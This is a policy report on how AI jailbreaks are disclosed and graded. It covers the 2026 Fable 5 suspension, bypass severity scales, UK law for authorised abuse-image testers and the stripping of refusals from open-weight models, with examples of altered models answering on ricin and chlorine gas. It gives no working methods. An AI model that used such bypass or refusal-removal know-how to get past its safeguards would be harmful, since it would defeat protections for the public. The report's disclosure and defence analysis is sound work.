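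Accounts of the Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's side described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. The Decoder reports that the 90-minute deadline came with the formal order instead. The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from both models, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it blocked access for everyone by about 10 p.m.

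The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. The suspension lasted 18 days counting to the end of the controls, or 19 counting to Fable 5's return.

### How serious the bypass was

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's case in a post on 13 June, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the guardrails that separated the consumer model from the full cyber capabilities of Mythos. He said the government asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined. Sacks added that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos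 to be regulated as a cyberweapon, and he considered a bypass that let people operate such a weapon serious.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that other public models could do the same work. In its later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report. All eight models it tested on the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had spoken with the technical staff involved, also said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed his open letter asking the government to reverse the order.

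Sacks judged the bypass by what the safeguard was meant to block, while Anthropic judged it by what the researchers had actually obtained. Sacks would be right if a method that produces one blocked answer could also produce the dangerous ones. But a method can unblock harmless requests that the filters block as a safety margin without unblocking the dangerous material they exist to stop. Anthropic says that Amazon's method unblocked only such harmless requests, and the administration has not published evidence that it did more.

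Anthropic's evidence has an obvious weakness because the company ran the comparison itself and chose the outside expert who read the report. But that expert, Moussouris, co-wrote the international standards on vulnerability disclosure and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic also says that researchers at the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the episode and found both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has the better case on the severity of this bypass.

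Anthropic's response is harder to defend. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused the company of a "lack of seriousness" and told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had fixed the flaw or paused access. Anthropic eventually built a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Moussouris had argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She seems to have been wrong about the first point but right about the second, since the filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

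### Telling the developer, the government or the public

Amazon took the first step that custom requires when it notified Anthropic. If its researchers began work after the launch, Anthropic had at most two days before the White House also knew. That is very short compared with the usual software security embargo of a few months, but an embargo restricts publication. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) notes that finders could traditionally share a flaw privately with affected parties while the developer worked on it. A government responsible for banks and power grids can reasonably claim to be one of those parties, and a proper recipient under ACM's duty to report major risks.

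How the finding reached officials is easier to criticise. ACM's caution about careless reports applies here, because a phone call between a chief executive and a Treasury Secretary is a poor way to pass on a technical finding. Officials most needed a comparison with other companies' models. Jassy told Bessent that his concern extended to all of them, but the order applied to only one company.

A person who reports a flaw can't control what a government does with it. The administration was already in dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Amazon's warning may have triggered the order without being the main reason for it. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at LawAI, told them the order was on "very shaky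 legal ground", but Anthropic complied within hours.

The government had no established office for receiving such reports. Officials were still setting up a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, which an executive order of 2 June had provided for. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends a standing process run by CAISI and the National Security Agency. Their staff would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on models from across the industry, judge the risk and decide what the public could safely know. Under such a process, the comparison that Anthropic published on 30 June would have come before the government issued any order.

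Anthropic has since promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to take part in the clearinghouse. Anyone who reports a serious bypass to the company can now expect officials to hear of it, so a separate report to the government is less necessary, at least for Anthropic's models. A direct report still makes sense if the developer has ignored the flaw or criminals are already using it.

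In the same week, someone using the name Pliny publicly posted an alleged bypass of Fable 5. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the bypass defeated the strongest safeguards or produced truly dangerous content, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Public posting lets outsiders check a claim, which almost nobody could do with Amazon's report. But if the bypass works, attackers can use it too, so ACM's exception for access in the public good is a poor justification for posting a working method.

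A developer can tell customers that its safeguards are fallible without publishing instructions for defeating them. Anthropic did this in its documentation for Fable 5. According to CNAS, the company disclosed that Britain's AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak within hours and extended it to longer, more autonomous tasks within days.

### When the developer does not answer

Coordinated disclosure depends on the developer replying. In the summer of 2026, the security firm Mindgard reported a bypass to Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, and at first got no answer. Mindgard had to work out how long it was obliged to keep the bypass private without a reply. Amazon's finding, by contrast, got the attention of the developer and members of the cabinet within days.

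Other researchers have had similar trouble. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability reporting programmes they have. Google has buttons in its product for flagging a bad answer, but users can't describe the method and get no acknowledgement that anyone has read the complaint. Google says such flaws need long-term work that a reporting programme wouldn't speed up. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

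They also suggest that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from acknowledging reports, because doing so creates a record that plaintiffs could later use. That is plausible, but outsiders couldn't tell this apart from a developer having too few staff to reply.

No rule sets how long a finder should wait before publishing. In software, the custom is a few months, partly because customers take time to install a patch. The developer of a hosted model can change it for everyone at once, so a wait of several months is hard to justify for most hosted models. Anthropic deployed its new filter in under three weeks, although it was under government pressure and its best product was offline. With a downloadable model, a fix can't reach the copies people already have, so waiting for one protects fewer of them. Publishing the full method also does more lasting harm, because those copies stay vulnerable.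 The finder therefore has grounds to announce the flaw sooner but withhold the method for longer, perhaps permanently.

If the developer doesn't reply, the finder can turn to a coordinator. CERT/CC, a centre at the Software Engineering Institute, has passed reports of software flaws between finders and companies since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into the same process. The tool is new and developers don't have to cooperate, but using it gives the finder a dated record of having tried to report the problem. A developer's failure to reply may justify a public warning, but it doesn't justify releasing dangerous instructions, which could hurt people who aren't responsible for that failure.

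A confidentiality agreement can restrict whom a researcher may tell about a bypass. Anthropic and OpenAI both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and similar weapons, and both require participants to sign one. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to disclose even resolved flaws without the company's consent. It is unclear whether a participant who finds that the same method works on another company's model may warn that company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want agreements that keep prompts and harmful answers confidential but let researchers inform governments and other affected developers, and describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these developers, and reports that even his group can't make them act on a finding.

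Anthropic's programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, set up after the June episode, comes close to what Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its differences from the weapons programme to outside pressure, since they see no sign that cybersecurity is the graver risk.

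### Two scales for grading a bypass

In June there was no agreed way to rate how serious a bypass was. Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners on a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it published in July. The Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum advises against relying on the framework before comments close on 21 December.

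Anthropic's draft has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score the jailbreak on four axes and add up the results. The first axis is capability gain, the attacker's advantage over existing tools. This score is lower if an expert has to pick the few useful answers out of many bad ones. If it is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise, for instance when no fix is expected, but may not lower.

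A researcher who posts a method publicly raises its severity score, because discoverability is one of the scoring axes. On that axis, a specialist technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero, while a public one receives the maximum score.

The Forum grades four similar components from zero to three. Capability gain and capability scope measure how serious a jailbreak is, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely someone is to use it. Suppose a bypass gets a model to find old software flaws that free scanners find just as well. The bypass also works without redesign for an unrelated cyber task that existing tools already do. A novice can use it with little effort, and it is on a public website.

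| Component | What zero means | What three means | Score here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing tools | About what the model could do with no safeguards | 0 |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyber task | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | A novice can automate a task with little effort | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up | 3 |

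The rating stays at the bottom, even though the component scores add up to nine out of twelve, because capability gain scored zero and the Forum treats it as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. The other three components describe how widely and easily an extra capability could spread, and here there is none. If the same method unlocked everything the model could do without safeguards, capability gain would score three and the total would be twelve.

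By Anthropic's own tests, the bypass that led to Fable 5's shutdown would have scored zero for capability gain. Techzine objected in July that Anthropic was trying to set the rules for the whole industry, and noted that OpenAI was not among the named partners. That objection is weaker now that the Forum, which includes OpenAI, has released a very similar scale. However, the Forum is made up of developers, who benefit when bypasses of their models score low.

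A more serious problem is that the baseline on both scales depends on what else attackers can use. On the Forum's scale, according to Tom's Hardware, this includes other models with fewer safeguards. One company's poor safeguards can therefore lower the score of a bypass in another company's model, even though the second company's filter failed.

Some earlier scoring systems ignored the baseline, meaning whether the answers were already easy to find elsewhere. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, for example, rates a technique on how many vendors and models it affects, how many forbidden subjects it can be adapted to and how good the answers are. In a worked example, a technique scores 6.95 out of ten if it affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, adapts to two of three subjects and produces answers of 80% quality. The score is a worse guide to danger than the Forum's scale, but a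 better guide to how many companies need a warning.

### Using a score to decide whom to tell

A severity score is most useful for deciding how quickly to act and how much to withhold. A high score justifies an urgent report to the developer and, if the developer is slow, to the government. A zero for capability gain is a good reason not to contact the Treasury, but the flaw should still be reported because the developer's filter missed something it was meant to catch. The Forum says that a zero doesn't make a flaw harmless and that developers should deal with it through their ordinary policies.

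Someone who finds a bypass may not be able to work out its score. Measuring capability gain means trying the same task on other companies' models, possibly without their permission, and knowing enough about computer intrusion to judge the answers. Anthropic needed eight models to settle this for one exploit. A lone researcher will usually do better to send the developer her evidence with a rough estimate than to wait until she has a score. Neither of these cybersecurity scales would help someone whose bypass produces instructions for a chemical weapon.

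Both scales also leave out what a particular model is connected to. Kumari reports Microsoft's view that the severity of an incident depends more on its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, than on the technique. A bypass that teaches an attacker nothing new can still expose patients' records if a hospital has connected the model to its database. Whatever the jailbreak's score, the hospital then needs to know about it at least as urgently as the developer does.

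## Tests whose output is itself illegal: the United Kingdom's authorised testers

A company can invite testers to bypass its safeguards and promise not to sue them, but it can't make the model's output legal. This hardly matters for most forbidden output. For example, a tester who gets a model to write a phishing email can save it and send it to the developer as evidence. But if an image model produces child sexual abuse imagery during a test, the tester may have committed one crime by making it and may commit another by sending it to the developer.

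The United Kingdom's ban on child sexual abuse images covers realistic computer-generated images as well as photographs. Creating or possessing them is an offence "regardless of intent", according to the law firm CMS's *UK proposes new law to combat AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* (2025). Even a tester who produced such an image by accident could be committing an offence, as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse imagery online and gets it removed, points out in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025).

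The Home Office was slightly more cautious in the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), saying that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they tested a model for this material, so they couldn't tell when their safeguards failed. The caution is justified, because British law already has a defence for people who can prove they needed to make an image to prevent, detect or investigate crime. But that defence mainly suits police officers and similar investigators, and an AI company that relied on it would risk its employees going to prison.

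### What Parliament enacted

The government's solution is to let ministers choose testers and give those testers a defence. Its Crime and Policing Bill already contained a power to authorise tests for child abuse imagery. On 12 November 2025 the government tabled amendments to replace this with a wider power. Home Office minister Hanson explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that the new power would also cover advice on grooming children, extreme pornography, and intimate images of adults who had not consented.

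The bill received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, and some of it took effect on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police forces. The testing power, in section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), took effect in June. But section 111 only allows the Home Secretary or another Secretary of State to make regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve in draft. Until those regulations exist, testers have no defence under the scheme, even if they relied on the government's announcement. Ministers do not appear to have made any regulations or authorised any testers by early December 2026.

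The power covers tests of tools that someone may have built to make prohibited material, and tests of whether any other technology, such as an ordinary image generator, could make it. Section 111 doesn't restrict who can apply. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) mentions AI developers and charities such as the IWF, and the Home Office memorandum adds that ministers could authorise officials in government departments. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) expects the government to authorise only "a small number of organisations", so an independent researcher can apply but probably has little chance of approval.

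Once Parliament has approved the regulations, ministers can authorise individual testers without its further approval. The UK government argues that testers will change over time and that delays could leave gaps in testing. The arrangement gives ministers considerable discretion over a defence to very serious crimes.

The conditions have not yet been written. Ministers may change or withdraw an authorisation, attach conditions to it, and charge fees to recover their costs. They may also make breaching a condition an offence punishable only by a fine. AISI and the Home Office planned to consult industry, child-safety organisations, police and academics on the details. The UK government promised to set up a group of experts to help protect sensitive data, prevent illegal images from leaking and look after the researchers who have to see them.

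Testing without authorisation is still as risky as before, even if the developer has agreed to it. It is less clear what would happen to an authorised tester who broke a condition, for instance by keeping images longer than the rules allowed. She might face only the fine, or she might also lose her defence to the underlying offence, which can carry a prison sentence. The regulations need to settle this, because few people will volunteer for the work if a record-keeping mistake could lead to a conviction for a sexual offence.

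### Tools made to generate abuse imagery

Section 72 of the Act also makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess or supply such a thing. A thing can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so the offence can cover an altered model or a file that modifies one. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Sections 73 and 74 create equivalent offences in Northern Ireland and Scotland.

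Section 72 fills a gap in the law, which already banned abuse images but not the models used to generate them. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet describes offenders who train off-the-shelf models on abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results. The IWF found one anonymous webpage with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

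The provisions have come into force at different times. In the official text of 25 August 2026, the position was as follows.

| Provision | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Section 72 | Bans tools for creating child sexual abuse images in England and Wales | Not in force |
| Section 99 | Bans making, adapting or supplying tools for fake intimate images of adults | In force since 29 June |
| Sections 111 and 112 | Let ministers create a defence for authorised testers | In force since 29 June |

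The commencement rules in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allow the government to choose when section 72 takes effect. The government does not appear to have announced a date by early December.

The UK government says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" because it targets people who optimise models for abuse. That is a fair reading for a developer whose general-purpose model has a weak filter, since she didn't make it for that use. It is less reassuring for a red team that fine-tunes a model to test whether its safeguards would withstand an offender's attempts, because the team has arguably adapted a tool for creating abuse images, even though it wants to prevent them. If a company commits the offence, a director or manager who consented to it is also guilty.

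The red team could argue that it acted to prevent crime, which is a defence under section 72, but it would have to prove this. The testing defence would be safer, because the section 72 offence is one of those that ministers can cover. The intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator, also have defences. So does anyone who possesses or supplies a tool without knowing or having cause to suspect what it is, which matters to companies that host or download other people's models.

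The list includes creating fake intimate images of adults but omits at least one related offence, that of making or adapting a tool for that purpose under section 99. An authorised tester who only runs somebody else's "nudification" program doesn't need a defence to section 99, because possessing the program isn't an offence under that section. But a tester who alters a model to test its resistance might need a defence. She could argue that she was preventing crime or had taken all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual images, but ministers could remove the doubt by adding the offence to the list.

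### The Internet Watch Foundation's figures

The government supported its amendments with figures that the IWF released the same day, comparing January to October 2025 with the same months of 2024.

| IWF measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of AI-generated abuse material | 199 | 426 |
| AI-generated images and videos | 6,459 | 5,560 |
| Items in Category A, the most severe | 2,621 | 3,086 |
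| Images of children aged two or under | 5 | 92 |

The government's headline figure was the number of reports, which more than doubled. The total number of images and videos fell by about 14%, which the government mentioned only in the notes to its press release. The two figures can move in opposite directions because a report refers to a webpage, which may contain one image or hundreds. The severity of the material is stronger evidence that the problem is worsening. Category A items, which include images of penetrative sexual activity and sadism, rose from 41% of the total to 56%.

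Later figures show a sharper increase in videos. The UK government reported that the IWF found 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, a rise of 26,385%. That percentage implies only 13 videos in 2024, so the number of videos is more informative. The government put the IWF's combined total for 2024 and 2025 at more than 15,000 AI-generated images and videos.

The figures are good evidence that action is needed but weaker evidence for this scheme. They don't show how many images came from commercial models whose developers would have fixed a flaw if they had been allowed to look for it. Offenders who train downloaded models on abuse images can undo whatever safeguards the original developer tested. The IWF hopes to become an authorised tester, and its findings depend partly on where it looks, but neither fact is a reason to doubt that the material exists.

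### Whether to make testing compulsory, and whether to allow it at all

Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the change but wanted testing to be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. Testing under section 111 is voluntary, so a developer that would rather not know what its model can produce doesn't have to apply. Careless developers are probably the least likely to volunteer.

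The best objection to compulsory testing is that it is too early. Parliament can't sensibly require companies to carry out a test that would expose their staff to prosecution, so the defence has to come first. There would also have to be enough authorised testers to examine every model covered, which a scheme for "a small number" of organisations couldn't provide. These problems justify delaying the duty, but not rejecting it. Once the scheme works, it will be hard to explain why a company may release a powerful image generator in Britain without having it tested under the scheme.

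Other rules may put some pressure on companies in the meantime. IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Ofcom proposed tougher measures against child abuse material on online platforms, including AI-generated material, with fines of up to 10% of global revenue. But rules about what platforms host would not necessarily make developers test their models before release.

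A more basic objection is that authorised tests can still create abuse images. A model that has learned from photographs of real children may reproduce a victim's face, and the victim has no say in the test. Stored images can leak, and the people who check them may suffer lasting distress. The government effectively concedes these risks by planning an expert group on leaks and staff welfare.

Defenders of testing can reply that an untested model may produce the same images for offenders, in unlimited numbers and with no duty to destroy them. This is persuasive if the test leads to a fix. But once one image has proved the flaw, it doesn't justify generating hundreds to measure the failure rate precisely. The objection therefore supports strict conditions more than a complete ban: testers should stop as soon as they have an answer, keep as little as possible and avoid repeating work another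 authorised body has done.

### The position in the United States

American federal law also bans possessing and distributing child sexual abuse images, including computer-generated ones that viewers can't distinguish from photographs of real children. A developer's safe harbour doesn't protect a tester from these laws, and neither does the Justice Department's 2022 charging policy, which concerns the CFAA.

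Federal law includes a narrow defence for someone who possessed fewer than three images, promptly destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement, and let nobody except law enforcement see them. This suits a tester who comes across an image by accident, but it is of little use to a red team that produces images systematically. A tester who sends an image to the developer as evidence would lose the defence.

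An American defendant has a constitutional argument that a British one lacks. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that appeared to show minors but involved no real children. The First Amendment still does not protect obscene images, and Congress passed a narrower law the following year. The two countries' courts can therefore reach different results on similar facts. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) examines this difference for forensic investigators. A company would be unwise to base a testing programme on the constitutional argument, because a model's output may be obscene or resemble an identifiable child.

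It is unclear whether Congress or any state has created a defence for AI testers comparable to the British one. Even with a state defence, testers could still face federal charges. Testers in the United States should therefore assume they have no general permission to generate this material.

### Testing without producing the images

AISI reports that most companies have had to use "indirect and imperfect methods". A developer can, for example, disconnect the image generator and check whether the filters block a prohibited request. It can compare training data with databases of digital fingerprints from known abuse images, so software can find matches without anyone looking at the images. It can also test whether the model produces sexual images of adults, where that is lawful, as a rough indication of how well its general restrictions work.

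Testing a filter in isolation doesn't show what the model would produce if a request got through. Fingerprints identify only images that investigators already know about, and a model may be able to generate abuse imagery even if its training data contained none. Testing text also carries legal risk, because written advice on abusing children can be illegal to possess in Britain, which is one reason for extending the testing power to grooming advice.

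If an abuse image appears unexpectedly, it is dangerous to follow the usual advice to preserve the evidence and send it to the developer. The tester should stop, avoid copying or forwarding the image, and get legal advice immediately about reporting and deleting it. She can still warn the developer, in words, that a safeguard has failed.

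## Removing refusals from open-weight models

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can alter her copy so that it stops refusing altogether, whereas a tester who jailbreaks a hosted chatbot leaves its refusals in place for everyone else. The downloader also has no account to lose, and nobody monitors her requests. The CFAA has little bearing on what she does to the copy because it is on her own machine. Section 1201 probably doesn't apply either, since the Copyright Office doubted that a model's safety training is an access control. Her duties come mainly from the model's licence, the rules of any site where she posts the result, and professional ethics.

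Developers train a model to refuse requests by changing its weights, the same numbers that hold its knowledge and skills. Anyone who has the weights can change them again to remove the refusals, and the altered model usually keeps most of its abilities. The developer can release a more resistant version later but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

### What the Financial Times tested

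In May 2026 the Financial Times published the results of tests it had run with Alice, a security company that evaluates models for AI developers. According to the full report, which The Irish Times republished as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the Financial Times used freely available software to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the toxicity of ricin.

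An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about dispersing chlorine gas in a crowded room, wrote code for stealing credit card details, and wrote stories describing child sexual abuse. British testers could have committed an offence if they had used an image model to produce equivalent pictures.

The ten-minute figure applies only to Llama 3.3. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) later applied it to both models, which the original report doesn't support. The newspaper also didn't report how many questions the testers asked, how often the altered models complied, or whether the answers were accurate and went beyond what a search engine would find. The test is good evidence that an amateur can remove refusals quickly, but weak evidence of how much harm the altered models could do.

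Both models already had successors. The developer of the removal software claimed to have removed Gemma 4's refusals within 90 minutes of its release, so the newer generation may be no more resistant.

Alice gave its findings to the newspaper without first notifying Meta, Google or GitHub, which hosted the software. This would be hard to defend for a new flaw in a hosted model. The usual reason for waiting, to allow time for a patch, is weaker here because no patch could reach the copies already downloaded and Google called the technique "a known technical challenge facing all open models". A warning could still have helped GitHub decide whether to keep hosting the software.

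### How many altered models there are

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the most detailed count, identified 12,360 repositories connected with refusal removal published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Of these, 3,471 held original altered models and 8,164 held compressed copies, which run more easily on ordinary computers. The rest held harmful training datasets or blends of several models.

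Other counts use different definitions. A report by the American broadcaster NPR, republished by WXXI News as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), found that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered with one common technique, up from about 600 in 2024. The security company ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models whose publishers labelled them as free of guardrails, and put their downloads at 22 million in 30 days. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified over 11,000 altered models by tracing relationships between models, which can reveal those that don't advertise the alteration.

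The totals overlap, so they can't be added together. All of them are small beside the 2.9 million models that Hugging Face hosted in July 2026, according to AI Forensics. Download counts don't measure the number of users, since one person or program may download a model many times. 10a Labs used an AI model to sort its search results and didn't check the sorting against human judgement, so its figures are approximate too.

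The growth in altered models is easier to establish than their total number. 10a Labs found that people published about 89 original altered models per month before a simple tool for removing refusals appeared in late 2025, and about 338 per month afterwards. ThreatDown's monthly count rose from 75 in July 2025 to a peak of 822 in April 2026.

Copying makes these models hard to withdraw. Other users repackaged each original an average of 2.4 times, and three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies. One of those accounts and its models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected the data, but copies elsewhere remained available.

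In September 2026, a start-up began selling access to open-weight models with their refusals removed. Plans started at $20 a month, according to Mills. SC Media, citing a TechCrunch report, said the company's stated purpose was to help defenders model attackers and test AI agents. Customers could add their own guardrails, but the company had not yet introduced robust identity checks.

10a Labs describes an established AI platform that commissioned an altered model from a well-known hobbyist and sold access to it alongside mainstream models. Volunteers then made 73 repackaged versions of it. A commercial product can therefore spread through the same free channels as amateur work, where the company that paid for it cannot control it.

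### What the licences and hosting rules forbid

A licence or hosting rule may forbid removing a model's refusals, or only certain uses of the altered model. Meta has done both in its policies for different versions of Llama.

| Rules | Is removal itself forbidden? | Other relevant conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 use policy | Yes, if intentional | Bans many harmful uses |
| Llama 3 use policy | No | Bans many harmful uses; requires disclosure of known dangers to users |
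| Gemma terms for models before Gemma 4 | Unclear | Bans harmful uses; restrictions pass to altered versions |
| Apache 2.0 and MIT licences | No | Mainly require people who share the model to keep legal notices |
| Hugging Face's content rules | No express ban | Ban malicious models; require uploaders to reduce some risks |

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids any action "to intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". It also forbids helping others to do so, which could cover someone who publishes instructions or an altered copy. Meta's *Use Policy* for Llama 3.2 contains the same clause and is part of the licence, so breaching the policy also breaches the licence. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* has no such clause. Llama 3.3, the model in the newspaper's test, came after 3.2, so its policy probably has the clause, and the newspaper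 may have broken Meta's terms by running the test.

The word "intentionally" protects a company that weakens refusals by accident while fine-tuning for something else. Meta left the word out of an otherwise similar clause for another model, Chameleon. A researcher might argue that the Llama clause doesn't cover harmless private work, because Meta lists the prohibited conduct among ways of violating the law or other people's rights, but the wording is broad enough that she would be unwise to rely on this argument.

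Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, last changed in April 2026, apply to models before Gemma 4. The terms allow modification, but anyone who distributes an altered version must mark the changed files and bind recipients to the same restrictions. If Google ends the agreement because of a breach, the user must delete every copy. Google also reserves the right to restrict use remotely, though it probably couldn't do so for a model running on an offline laptop.

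The 2024 version of Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* bans attempts to "override or circumvent safety filters." A trained refusal isn't a filter in the technical sense, but Google may have used the term loosely. The same clause also forbids intentionally driving the model to act against the policy, which suggests Google was mainly concerned with forbidden output.

Both companies have since chosen a more permissive licence. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced that the model uses Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows modification and has no list of forbidden uses. Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) gives the same licence for the open model Meta released in August, and Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* notes that the acceptable-use annex is gone. Removing refusals from these newer models doesn't breach the licence. Anyone who then uses them for fraud still breaks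 the law, but the developer can no longer object on contractual grounds.

Anyone who publishes a modified model is subject to the hosting site's rules. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a third-party record of the site's rules, describes a duty to take steps to reduce the risk before uploading content that people could use to generate child abuse or pro-terrorist material. Hugging Face also bans malicious models and datasets, and it reserves discretion to moderate other content as machine learning develops. These rules don't ban a model merely because it never refuses, but an uploader who deliberately removed every refusal, including those that guard against such material, would struggle to show that she had reduced the risk.

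GitHub told the Financial Times that it forbids content that directly supports unlawful active attacks. It allows source code that could be used to develop malware, because the code has educational value. By that reasoning, software that removes refusals can stay on GitHub even though some of its users are criminals.

### Whether anyone enforces these rules

Neither Meta nor Google appears to have sued anyone, or publicly ended anyone's licence, for removing a model's refusals. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that ten leading developers all published their use policies but disclosed little about how they implemented them.

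The lack of lawsuits is unsurprising, because many publishers use pseudonyms and a developer that gives a model away would struggle to prove financial losses. A person who gets a copy from a third party may never have seen the original terms, although under Google's terms, using the model counts as acceptance. A developer could sue for copyright infringement instead of breach of contract but, as Perlmutter noted, it is unsettled whether copyright protects models at all.

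Hugging Face does remove some models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that the site took down several models that imitated the Chinese president but kept similar ones of President Biden. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, notes in *Hugging Face* that the site promises to remove models that breach its policies, yet people have reported harmful ones there. 10a Labs doesn't say why the large redistributor's account disappeared, so that may or may not have been enforcement. Thousands of models are openly labelled as uncensored, so Hugging Face evidently doesn't remove models just because they lack refusals.

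### Worst-case testing before release

A developer may need to remove its own model's refusals to find out whether the model is safe to publish. Tests of the finished model can be misleading, because attackers may modify it first.

OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss this way before releasing it in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing, and its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero with little loss of ability. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in computer intrusion.

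The altered gpt-oss was compared with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 in cybersecurity and on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and on that one it scored a single point higher. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than a leading Chinese open model.

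On one biology test, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the version with its refusals removed scored higher than human experts. The zero therefore gave no information about the model's knowledge of biology. The altered version still did worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High level in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company released the original model but not the altered versions. Wallace and colleagues described their methods only in general terms to avoid helping attackers.

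The study probably made gpt-oss look riskier than it was relative to other companies' open models, because the researchers didn't give those models the same hostile training. The other models' worst-case abilities may have been greater than their scores suggest. Using existing models as a baseline is a more serious problem. If every developer may release something slightly more dangerous than what is already available, many small increases can add up to a large rise in total risk. OpenAI also judged its own product. Even so, this is the strongest example of legitimate removal, because the company learned something it needed to know and released nothing that attackers could use.

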